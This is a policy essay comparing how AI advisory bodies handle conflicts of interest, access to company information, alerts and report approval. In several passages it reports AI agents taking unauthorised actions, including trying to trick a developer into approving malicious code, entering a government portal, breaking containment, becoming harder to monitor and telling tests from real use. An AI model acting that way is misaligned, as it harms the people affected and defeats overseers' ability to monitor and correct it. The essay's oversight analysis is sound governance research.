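The EU has a stricter rule and specifies who enforces it. Article 10 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members of the Scientific Panel from any employment or contract with an AI provider "which could affect their independence". Members must also declare any interest, including those of close family, that might compromise their independence or reasonably be seen to do so. They must update the declaration when their circumstances change.

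The panel's secretariat looks for and manages conflicts of interest. The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks the rules. The Commission also considers conflicts when it picks members for a task, which can have the same effect as recusal.

In its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024), the Future of Life Institute asked for a two-week deadline for publishing declarations. The final text uses "without undue delay" instead, which is harder to enforce.

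The rule needs a qualifier such as "could affect" because a paid chatbot subscription is also a contract with an AI provider, and a ban on all such contracts would exclude much of the field. But the AI Office decides which contracts matter, and it is also the office the panel advises. An official who wanted to remove an awkward member could use a disputed consulting contract as a pretext, though there is no evidence that this has happened.

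The EU rule also has no cooling-off period. The bar runs from the time a candidate applies until the end of the term, so a researcher could leave a developer the day before applying and return the day after her term ends.

### How older bodies do it

Advisory bodies in medicine and climate science have had longer than those on frontier AI to develop conflict-of-interest rules. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' individual declaration-of-interest forms in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps the forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

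The IPCC's conflict-of-interest system is private, but an identifiable committee makes the judgments. The UN Panel has similar confidentiality but, as far as outsiders can tell, no such committee. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to adopt both a committee like the IPCC's and the medicines agency's openness. That seems right, since the Panel's members come from so many institutions that readers are unlikely to know much about most of them.

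### One professor under three rules

Suppose a frontier AI developer gives a European university €1 million for a professor's laboratory, along with free computing time on the developer's servers. The professor studies whether AI models behave deceptively. She has never worked for the developer and has no personal contract with it.

She could sit on the UN Panel. She would have to disclose the money, and the UN might ask her to stay out of some discussions, but readers of the Panel's report would not necessarily learn about the money or the request.

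The answer is less certain under the EU rule. On a narrow reading, she can serve because the company's contract is with her university, so she has no contractual relationship with a provider. On a broader reading, the contract could affect her independence because it pays for her research. The AI Office would have to choose between these readings. If it let her in, her published declaration should at least mention the funding, although Article 10 does not specifically require the amount.

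A full exclusion rule might bar anyone who has received money or other benefits from a developer in the past three years, directly or through an employer. Such a rule would exclude her, along with many of the people best able to judge her subject.

The table applies the three rules to other ties she might have.

| Her tie to the developer | UN rule | EU rule | Exclusion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal consulting contract | Disclose; can serve | Cannot serve if it could affect independence | Cannot serve |
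| Grant to her university | Disclose; can serve | Declare publicly; the bar may or may not apply | Cannot serve |
| Free computing credits | Disclose; can serve | Declare publicly; the bar depends on the terms | Cannot serve |
| Shares from an earlier job | Disclose; can serve | Declare publicly; the bar does not mention shares | Cannot serve if the rule covers shareholdings |
| Hope of a job there later | Probably nothing to disclose | Probably nothing to declare | No effect without a cooling-off period afterwards |

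It is probably best to let this professor serve, but to publish the amount of her funding and keep her out of any decision about her funder's models. A consulting contract is different because it pays her personally, and she can give it up for two years without sacking her research staff.

### Do ties change votes?

The best evidence comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on drugs. The votes and many of the experts' ties to drug companies are public, so researchers can compare them.

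In *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (2006), Lurie and colleagues reviewed the agendas and transcripts of 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004. At least one voting participant disclosed a conflict at 73 percent of the meetings, but only about 1 percent of members recused themselves.

The researchers then looked at 76 meetings that voted on specific drugs. Participants with a conflict of any kind were about 10 percent more likely to support the drug. Excluding these participants' votes lowered support at most of the meetings but never changed the majority position. Lurie worked at Public Citizen, a consumer group that has long criticised the drug industry, so he had no obvious reason to play down the effect.

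*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) used a much larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. It used regression models to separate members with ties only to the sponsor, the company behind the drug, from members who also had ties to its competitors.

| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with members who had no ties |
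|---|---|
| Sponsor only | 1.49 times |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 times (statistically indistinguishable from no effect) |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 times |

If a member without ties is equally likely to vote either way, these odds mean that a member tied only to the sponsor has about a 60 percent chance of voting in its favour, and a member of the sponsor's advisory board has about an 83 percent chance. The 83 percent figure comes from a small subset of members, so the size of that effect is less certain than its direction.

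Neither study proves that the ties changed anyone's mind. Companies like to hire experts who already think well of their products, which could produce the same pattern. A committee that leans towards the sponsor is a concern in either case, but the remedy depends on the cause. Making members sell their shares might work if the money sways them, but it wouldn't change the views of members who favoured the product before they had any ties to a company.

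The FDA also screens members before they vote, so the studies say little about what people with the most serious conflicts would have done.

### What carries over to AI

Pham-Kanter's result applies best to a decision about one company's model. The EU Scientific Panel needs a simple majority of its members to send the AI Office a qualified alert, so a vote on an alert would closely resemble an FDA vote on a drug. A member with financial ties only to the model's developer would be the most important to exclude. A professor with grants from the developer and three of its rivals would be less of a concern. None of the three rules in the worked example makes this distinction.

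Drug companies compete for sales, so money from a rival may offset money from the sponsor. This may not apply to general reports on AI, because developers, though they also compete, often share an interest in how strictly governments treat all of them. A professor funded by four developers might have four reasons to favor leniency on compulsory testing, with no opposing interest to offset them.

Nobody has done an equivalent study of an AI body, and it would be difficult at present. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) records a "broad consensus" but no votes, and the members' declarations are not available to compare with what they said. The FDA effect therefore can't be assumed to be the same size in AI bodies. The studies do justify asking AI advisers about their ties, and specifically whether a member depends on one company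 or several.

### Ties that declarations miss

Industry ties can easily go unnoticed, as Casper and colleagues show in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. In 2024 seventeen authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting far-reaching rules. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen had industry roles that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including Databricks and World Labs. A note added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name the affiliations.

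An AI researcher would probably have recognised most of these roles, but a legislator might have seen only a list of university professors. That is a failure of disclosure, though it does not show that the ties shaped the argument of the article, which twelve other people also signed. Casper and colleagues have a reason to press the point because they disagree with the article's position, but their criticism of the disclosure would be fair even if the article were right.

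A company role is easy to declare, but shares are harder to assess, especially in a private company, where their value may depend on a future funding round. Former employees can keep their shares long after they leave, so a useful declaration would cover current holdings as well as current employers.

Much of a research grant's influence comes from the prospect of the next one. A professor who feels no gratitude for last year's money may still need more to pay two doctoral students whose salaries run out in the spring. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, an Irish civil-liberties group's warning about the EU body, cites reporting on Google's payments to professors. Computing credits can create more dependence than cash, because some experiments on frontier models are impossible without the developer's cooperation. A declaration would list the credits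 but not the experiments the professor would be unable to run without them.

The hope of a later job is the hardest tie to police, because there is no contract or payment to declare and the member may not have told anyone about it. The obvious remedy is a cooling-off period after the term, but that would be a lot to ask of unpaid UN Panel members, who would have to give up future work without compensation.

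Money can also go to an adviser's organisation. Yoshua Bengio is on the expert advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research-funding programme run by Britain's AI Security Institute with money from government, industry and philanthropy. Kahl reports that the programme also funds a project Bengio leads at LawZero, the non-profit he founded, with a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months. The government announced the project publicly. In October 2026 it told the House of Lords that the advisory board has no role in choosing grants, which is an important safeguard. Its answer did not say what interests the board's members had declared or what recusal arrangements applied, although the parliamentary question had asked about both.

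Kahl objects that each institution checks its own decision and none has to show that it considered an expert's roles together. He does not accuse Bengio of anything. For someone on as many bodies as Bengio, a single declaration that all of them could see would be more useful than several separate ones.

Rules about AI companies can also leave out the people who finance them. Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that in September 2026 the UN acknowledged "conflicts" after an investigation into the UN Panel's links with donors who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU's bar covers contracts with AI providers, so it might not apply to a comparable tie between a member and an investor.

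### When the evidence comes from the developer

Even members with no ties to AI companies would rely partly on those companies for information. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Companies also choose what not to publish. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, although other developers could have learned from one. Oweke adds that some of the American companies whose employees sit on the UN Panel have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

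The UN Panel's preliminary report shows how this can affect an advisory body. Its section on dangerous cyber capabilities relies on three sources for its claims about Anthropic's Mythos model, according to flyingpenguin's blog post *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*. Two are Anthropic pages, and the third is a blog post by Mozilla, which took part in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations access to the model. The critic calls this a closed circle of self-interested documents.

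Mozilla has reason to care whether the claims are true, because it makes software that the model could attack. But it was also a partner that Anthropic had chosen. A reader who saw three citations might reasonably have assumed that at least one came from someone with no connection to Anthropic.

The Panel may not have had much choice. The United Nations report describes the institutions needed for independent assessment as "embryonic". Outside auditors have the same problem. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, and at the lower levels auditors depend more heavily on what the company tells them. The best current practice reaches only the first level. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and nobody yet has the technical means for such an audit.

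An advisory body can still say where its evidence comes from by marking whether each important claim about a model's abilities was tested by the developer, a partner of the developer or an unconnected group. This would take little work and need no one's permission. It would also show governments how much of what they know about frontier AI depends on claims from the companies that sell it.

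## Access to company information and the power to raise an alarm

An advisory body that relies on published research learns about frontier models late, and may never learn about some that developers keep for internal use.

*Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) argues that the systems most likely to cross a dangerous threshold are the ones outsiders cannot see. It cites a September paper by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, who expect AI that automates AI research to be used first inside companies, possibly "without external visibility". Mathematicians encountered a version of this problem on 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts produced by an internal model. They could check the proofs but could learn little from the manuscripts about what else the model could do.

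Governments have passed up chances to get more information from AI companies. In 2025 the United States revoked an order that required developers to report models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. China's final 2023 rules exempted unreleased systems, which the draft had covered.

The UN Panel works from existing research and has no power to demand a company's records. Guterres encouraged experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage further with the Panel after its September brief on the OpenAI agents, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Some may well do so, but they will choose what to share.

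Direct access makes the response to an incident much faster. In late July, agents that Britain's AI Security Institute was testing took 19 unauthorised actions, including trying to trick a real software developer into approving malicious code. The institute's security team spotted the traffic and contained the incident within about an hour, according to Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*, and the institute published a report on 4 August. By contrast, when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, the prime minister did not disclose it until 23 September, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

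### How the EU panel can ask for a company's documents

The EU Scientific Panel can request unpublished information, but only through the AI Office. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, only a rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, can make a request. At least a third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members, must authorise it.

The Commission appoints rapporteurs and may leave a task without one, so a request can stall before anyone votes. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but doing so does not make them rapporteurs.

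The rapporteur then has to show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than the task needs. This is difficult for someone who has never seen the documents, because the AI Office may reject a broad request as disproportionate and a narrow one may miss the relevant file.

Once a request is complete, the Office has two weeks to process it, weighing the panel's need for the information against the company's trade secrets. If the Office asks for more detail, the request counts as incomplete until the rapporteur answers, and the regulation does not limit how often the Office can ask.

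The Office must give reasons if it refuses a request. It also reports regularly on requests and decisions to the AI Board, where the member states are represented, so they would notice repeated refusals. But the regulation gives the panel no right of appeal.

Even a successful request can take a long time to produce information. Once the Office accepts that the information is necessary, it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission, which then writes to the company. The regulation sets no deadline for the company to answer.

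Only the rapporteur and the two contributors assigned to the task can read the documents, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use them only for the stated purpose and explain how the readers will keep them confidential. The Office can still withhold the documents if it foresees a risk to data security.

### How a qualified alert works

The panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. It can also do so if it suspects that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class, which the law presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Suspicion is a sensible standard because a panel that needed proof would usually have to wait for the company to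 supply it.

An alert needs a simple majority of all members, which is 31 of 60, so missing the vote has the same effect as voting against. The panel's rules of procedure can provide for a "silence procedure", in which silence counts as consent. Using it for alerts would make a majority much easier to reach.

The draft regulation had set a higher voting threshold for an alert, a qualified majority. The Future of Life Institute objected that this was unnecessary because an alert does not automatically put a model in the regulated class, and the final text dropped the requirement.

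The alert must include a contact at the developer, the panel's reasons and the relevant facts. The AI Office then has two weeks to start measures or close the alert. Here too, the two weeks begin only when the file is complete, and the Office can pause them by asking for more information.

"Measures" can mean evaluating the model, demanding that the developer reduce the risk, or simply requesting more documents. So even if the panel wins the vote and persuades the Office, the only result could be a letter asking the company for documents.

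The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses a request for documents, but not when it closes an alert. An alert backed by 31 experts should get at least as much explanation as a document request backed by 20.

### An example with an unreleased model

Suppose a former employee of an AI company tells a panel member about an unreleased model that can break into power-grid control systems. The company is using the model internally, and nobody outside has seen its test results.

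The panel could send an alert at once. If 31 members voted for it on 11 January and the file was complete, the AI Office would have up to two weeks, until 25 January, to decide, but could do so the same day. It would be difficult to persuade 31 people to accuse a company based on one former employee's account.

More cautious members would ask for the test results first. The table assumes that the panel already has a rapporteur, the Office uses its full two weeks each time, the company takes three weeks to answer, and the readers need one week.

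| Date | Step | Votes and documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Rapporteur sends the request | 20 votes; the purpose, and proof that the request is necessary and limited |
| 25 January | AI Office approves, and the Commission writes to the company | A Commission decision |
| 15 February | Company answers, and three members get access | The company's test results; the rapporteur's declaration and description of safeguards |
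| 22 February | Panel votes and sends the alert | 31 votes; a contact at the company, the reasons and the facts |
| 8 March | AI Office's deadline to open measures or close the alert | A decision by the Office |

This route takes eight weeks. If the Office decided on the day it received each file, the earliest it could act would be 8 February. If it asked one question at the end of each two-week period, and the panel took a week to answer each time, the deadline would move to 19 April.

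Only three members have read the documents, so at least 28 of the votes on 22 February have to come from members who have not. On a strict reading of the confidentiality rules, the three could not tell the others what they had found. Their colleagues would have to trust them, or the AI Office would have to agree to a summary that the whole panel could see.

The Office might also close the alert because the model is unreleased. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover models in testing because of its research exemption. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official has said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market.

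The official's reading would cover the attack on Hugging Face. It would be little help in the example, where the alert is meant to stop the model before it gets out. The panel could argue that a company using a model for its daily work is no longer just testing it, but that argument is unsettled.

### What the panel has done since June 2026

The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June, two months before gaining the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models. The first incidents had become public by the end of July, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about them beforehand, officials said in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

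The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Wright. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, later said about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about security and guidance on how outside evaluations should work. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites.

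The panel held its special meeting on 9 October. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, members discussed loss of control, self-improving AI and "monitorability", meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. On 6 November, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions.

The Office asked the companies to list every case in which a model had broken containment, and to say whether the EU was affected and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk. The panel contributed to these questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The October meeting covered the reports about monitoring, but the Commission has not revealed who proposed which question.

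Punto Informatico attributes the earlier requests to the panel's advice too, but the Commission mentions only the questions that members have supplied since 9 October.

According to the Commission's account, the Office was writing to the companies anyway, and the experts helped with the questions. The account does not mention a rapporteur's request or a vote by 20 members. This simpler approach is faster than the formal procedure and may prove more useful in ordinary times, but it works only when the Office wants to know the answer. The formal power exists for cases where the Office does not want to know.

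The panel first met in person on 23 November. The AI Office briefed members on its enforcement work and invited them to suggest topics. Members discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Nearly six months after the appointments, the panel was still deciding what to work on in most of these areas, although it had spent part of that time on the incidents.

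No qualified alert had become public by early December 2026, and the Commission's account of the November meeting mentions none. This is only weak evidence that the panel has not sent one, because alerts are not on the regulation's list of documents that must be published. An alert about the summer's best-known incidents would have told the AI Office little, since it already knew about them.

However, the Office did not know about all of them. Virkkunen said in November that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked the full picture, and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). An alert would be most useful in cases like these, if a panel member learned of them before the press did.

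### What secrecy costs

The UN Panel can publish everything it knows, but most of that is already public. Members of the EU panel may learn much more, but they sign a confidentiality declaration, and the Commission can dismiss anyone who breaks it. The panel's opinions are normally public, but the Commission can withhold any that would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the "strategic interests of the Union".

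There are good reasons for some of this. A company will share a candid account of a failed safeguard more readily if it expects the account to stay confidential. Publishing the details of a new hacking technique could help people use it.

The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell whether the system works. If the panel sent three alerts and the AI Office closed all of them, the public record would look the same as if the panel had sent none. A member who thought the Office was wrong could not explain why without risking her seat.

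The Future of Life Institute proposed a compromise in 2024. The Commission would publish alerts without identifying the model or the developer, and the AI Office would publish a summary of what it decided. The final regulation includes neither idea.

Removing the company's name may not do much to hide its identity, because only about ten companies received the security questions and a description of the risk might fit just one or two of them. The Office would do better to start by publishing the number of alerts and how each one ended. It could release the details once the developer had fixed the problem, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws. A count would reveal no trade secrets and would make the panel harder to ignore quietly.

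### Proposals for wider access

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that outside evaluators should have permanent access to AI companies to verify safety measures. Elon Musk suggested that competing laboratories test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate. Competitors have the skills to do this, but they would have reasons to find fault or copy what they saw.

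An open letter to EU leaders in November asked for public bodies to have the capacity to verify what companies report about their computing power and test results, because the AI Act's strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations. Finland and Norway have led a call for an international institution that could convene governments when a model crosses a capability threshold. Signatories from 29 countries and the European Commission had backed the call by late October, according to Bello.

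The Commission has already introduced a more modest channel, a whistleblower tool with confidentiality protections, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. An employee could use it to report an unreleased model that no outside researcher has heard of. The regulation on the panel does not require the AI Office to pass such reports on to the panel's members, though doing so would take little effort.

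Developers have a serious security argument against wider access. Each new reader gives thieves and foreign intelligence services another person to target, and most members of the EU panel are academics whose computers were not set up to protect such material. Records of tests for dangerous capabilities can contain instructions for causing harm. Wider access could also reveal a company's training methods to rivals, but this commercial objection deserves less weight.

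The security argument is strongest for a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. It is much weaker for incident reports and summaries of test results, which are most of what an advisory panel needs. Members could read these on the AI Office's secure system without taking copies home. It would be reasonable to let more than three members read them when the panel is about to vote on an alert.

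Access to company information would still leave some questions unanswered, because the companies do not know everything. Virkkunen said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test that finds no problems may be misleading. METR, which measures how long a task an AI agent can complete alone, warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It estimated about 17 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos.

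An advisory body also needs enough people to read what companies disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving their agents, according to an Axios report cited by Fladgate. A rapporteur and two contributors with other jobs could review only a small sample, and they would probably have to rely on the companies to tell them which incidents were worth reviewing.

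## Who sets the agenda and who can change the text

Experts with good evidence can still produce a weak report if other people choose the questions, set too short a deadline or soften the conclusions. The table covers the stages of a report, from the choice of topic to publication, for three of the AI bodies and for the IPCC, the climate panel that people most often compare them with.

| Stage | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel | EU Scientific Panel |
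|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | Governments help define the questions | The chair decides the scope | The General Assembly sets limits; the Panel chooses within them | The AI Office requests tasks; members can also start their own |
| Time per report | Five to seven years | About a year | A year | Depends on the task |
| Staff | Secretariat at the World Meteorological Organization | Secretariat at Britain's AI Security Institute | Secretariat coordinated by the UN's digital office | Secretariat from the AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre |
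| Drafting | Scientists | Writers whom the chair appoints | Members, with drafting staff from the UN University | Rapporteurs and contributors whom the Commission appoints |
| Approval | Governments approve the summary line by line | The chair has the final say | "Broad consensus" of the members | Under rules that the secretariat must agree to |
| Release | After governments approve the summary | Ahead of an AI summit | Before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance | By the secretariat, which can hold back confidential material |

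### Topics and deadlines

Governments can influence a report most easily by ruling out a subject before work starts. The General Assembly limited the UN Panel to non-military AI. According to the United Nations report of July 2026, the Panel takes this to also exclude the misuse of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military domain. Even candid members might therefore never discuss whether a frontier model could help an army develop a nerve agent.

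Within those limits, the Panel picks its own topics for thematic briefs, and it has also offered to take on tasks that member states set. Public requests are not improper, but the members are unpaid and have other jobs, so each request they accept leaves less time for subjects that governments would rather avoid.

The UN set the Panel's deadline to fit a diplomatic meeting. It had planned for the Panel to present its first annual report at the Global Dialogue, which brought together governments, companies, academics and civil society in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In three months, the members held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. To meet the deadline, they reduced the report to a preliminary one, which they published on 1 July.

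A deadline like this is useful because governments are more likely to read a report they are about to discuss. They had five days to read this one. The Panel can also publish at other times, as it did in September with its brief on OpenAI's agents. Guterres endorsed it the same day, while leaders were in New York for the General Assembly, according to dpa-AFX.

The EU's pay rules favour the Commission's questions. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, rapporteurs and contributors earn a fee for tasks the AI Office requests, but members get nothing for an alert they start themselves. Three members can ask for a hearing with outside witnesses, but the chair does not have to pass on the request. If a hearing takes place, the secretariat must publish its conclusions.

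The choice of chair therefore matters. The panel recommends one of its members by simple majority, and the Commission appoints the chair. The regulation does not specify whether the Commission must follow the recommendation. The secretariat also proposes the panel's rules of procedure and must agree to them, so officials from the office the panel advises can block a change in how the panel votes.

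### Secretariats

A secretariat can usually get changes made without ordering them, because its staff circulate drafts, summarise comments and plan meetings, and busy members often accept what they are given.

Governments worried about this when they negotiated the UN Panel. According to Oweke, they did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, and preferred to draw on all the UN agencies that work on AI. He describes agencies competing for mandates and shrinking donations, and lobbying governments to favour them. The digital office ended up coordinating the secretariat anyway, with staff from other agencies.

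An office whose future depends on the UN having a role in AI governance has reason to welcome findings that support such a role. The preliminary report calls a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". Knowing who first drafted that sentence would help readers judge whether the office influenced it, though the idea may be sound and may have come from the members themselves.

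The UN says the secretariat does not direct the Panel's scientific work. A partial safeguard is that the three people from the UN University who helped with editing and drafting answered to the Panel on matters of substance, although they had to share what they produced with the secretariat. The preliminary report also lists nine rapporteurs, who are staff of UN departments and agencies, not members of the Panel. The safeguard does not mention them. Three of the rapporteurs are from UNESCO, which has its own Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, and the Panel plans a brief on whether such instruments work.

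Panel members have the status of UN "experts on mission", and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. The promise should help members refuse orders, but it does less to protect the text from outside influence when someone offers them helpful draft wording just before a deadline.

The secretariat of the International AI Safety Report has a larger formal role. Under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), it advises the chair on whom to appoint as writers, collates governments' comments and coordinates the edits that follow. The chair can overrule it. Britain agreed to provide the secretariat until the participating countries find a long-term international host for it, according to the UK government (2025).

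### Three ways to approve a text

Representatives of 195 governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. A delegate who objects to the word "likely" can hold up a sentence until the other delegates accept "possible". The scientists remain responsible for the much longer report the summary is based on.

Governments find it hard to disown a report after arguing over every sentence of it. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) credits this involvement with bringing the findings directly into national and international policy. It also reports the accusation that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions about climate impacts for the sake of compromise. The IPCC's slow timetable would be a bigger problem for AI than for climate. If scientists had begun an assessment on that timetable when ChatGPT came out in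 November 2022, they would publish it between late 2027 and late 2029.

The chair of the International AI Safety Report decides its scope, writers and final wording. Governments' nominees meet at least twice during the work and see a near-final version. If they still disagree, they can have their objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. Ireland's nominee did this with the 2024 interim report, noting a concern that its tone was "excessively negative". Readers learned of the disagreement, but the findings did not change.

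These procedures were written only for the first report, in its interim and final versions. In July 2025, during work on the second report, the UK government still described the same system of advice and noted dissent. Pouget and colleagues complain that Britain set the procedures unilaterally, while the British government says the chair and the nominees agreed them. Both could be true if Britain wrote the rules and the others accepted them.

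The drawback of this system is that a government that cannot change the text may withdraw. The US Commerce Department was named on the 2025 edition. American officials commented on drafts of the 2026 edition but declined to back the final version, according to the chair, and the United States is missing from Bengio's list of the 29 countries that nominated advisers. China, the EU and Britain stayed. It is unclear whether the American officials objected to the content. The United States also left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement in January 2026, so its refusal may have been part of a wider withdrawal from international projects.

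The Americans' refusal does not seem to have weakened the report. Under the IPCC's rules, the same officials could have demanded softer wording in the summary as a condition of their approval.

Governments do not approve the UN Panel's text, and no chair has the final say. The Panel's 40 members have to agree among themselves, and they can weaken a finding as much as diplomats can.

### The Umeå critique

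On 8 July, a week after the preliminary report came out, Tucker and four colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden published a detailed criticism of how the Panel works. They object that readers cannot see how the Panel reached its conclusions, though they do not doubt the members' integrity.

The critics' first complaint is that the Panel obscured disagreement among scientists, although its mandate is to document where they disagree as well as where they agree. The only acknowledgement they found was a note that no member endorses every point. This slightly misquotes the note, which says that no member is "expected to endorse every single point". The original wording is even less informative because it leaves open whether anyone disagreed about anything.

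The preliminary report does include a chapter on gaps, which lists seven areas where the evidence is too thin for confident conclusions. It explains, for example, that forecasts of AI's effect on productivity diverge because they rest on different assumptions. This partly answers the complaint, but experts can also disagree after reading the same studies, and the chapter does not set out any members' rival positions.

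The critics also ask why the Panel emphasized frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gave much less attention to the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause. They note that these priorities match the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. The executive summary does not fully support the criticism of the Panel's emphasis. Its section on risks begins with AI-generated child sexual abuse material, deepfakes and harm to users' mental health before turning to catastrophic outcomes. Three of the eight headline findings concern unequal access to AI or the conditions that countries need to benefit from it.

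The critics have a stronger case about method. According to the executive summary, the Panel focused on "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but the summary does not explain how the members chose them, so a reader who thinks the balance is wrong has no stated reasoning to dispute.

Tucker and colleagues also object that the Panel dwelt on the inadequacy of governance frameworks when it could have built on laws already in force, such as the EU AI Act and China's binding rules on algorithms. They fear that dismissing such laws will encourage governments to act on impulse. Their example is an American export-control directive in June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days. The directive came before the Panel had published anything, so it illustrates the danger but does not show that the Panel adds to it. The Panel said it was cautious because there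 is little evidence on whether existing instruments work.

Another critic thinks that the neutral wording is itself political. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the Panel's definition of AI obscures the people who design these systems more than earlier definitions from the OECD and the EU did. The Panel defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of a developer. This is a good point about drafting, because 40 people can easily agree on a sentence that blames nobody. It is less convincing about the report as a whole, since Salvaggio himself quotes a passage that traces harm mainly to design and deployment decisions.

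Tucker and colleagues propose five remedies:

1. Publish a method that covers how the Panel weighs evidence, chooses priorities and treats minority views, and how much agreement counts as consensus.
2. Publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation, the evidence people submit and the Panel's responses to expert feedback.
3. Set out competing views with the basis for each, and use graded terms to show how strong the evidence is.
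4. Manage members' interests and donors' influence as well as disclosing them.
5. Pool the Panel's funding, and put a firewall between its scientific work and the digital office.

The Panel could adopt the remedies on method, records and disagreement by itself. The critics leave those on interests, funding and the firewall to member states and the UN Secretariat. Publishing a method would take little effort and would answer several of the critics' complaints. But full records of deliberation might stop a member whose government punishes dissent from speaking freely. Summaries of the arguments without names would keep most of the benefit of full records.

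The Panel does not appear to have replied, but some members discussed uncertainty at an event in New York in September, as reported in The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Bengio separated what scientists know about AI risks from what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said experts still disagree about the latter. He had warned in a July press release from the United Nations (2026) that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. At the September event, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". The two members' statements are compatible but differ in emphasis, and it would be useful to know where the other 38 members stand.

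### Political backing or candour

Governments pay more attention to a report they helped write, but taking part also lets them remove what they dislike. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a compromise while the UN was still negotiating. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government would write the annual report. A council of 40 member states, elected by the General Assembly, would then review it.

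Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent. Changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 states, so one government could not hold up the text as it can at the IPCC. The proposal includes states on the grounds that they will publicise and use a report they have approved. It favours voting because an annual report leaves no time to wait for consensus. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board also decides important matters by a two-thirds majority.

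The weakness is in the final vote, where approving the whole report would also take two-thirds. Fourteen states could therefore block approval, and the threat of this might lead the experts to soften a passage in advance. Morse and colleagues also want the leading AI countries to have seats automatically, so the United States and China would vote on findings about their own companies.

Footnotes are the better of the proposal's two parts because they show readers which government objects and to what, whereas readers can't see from the final text that a government has amended it.

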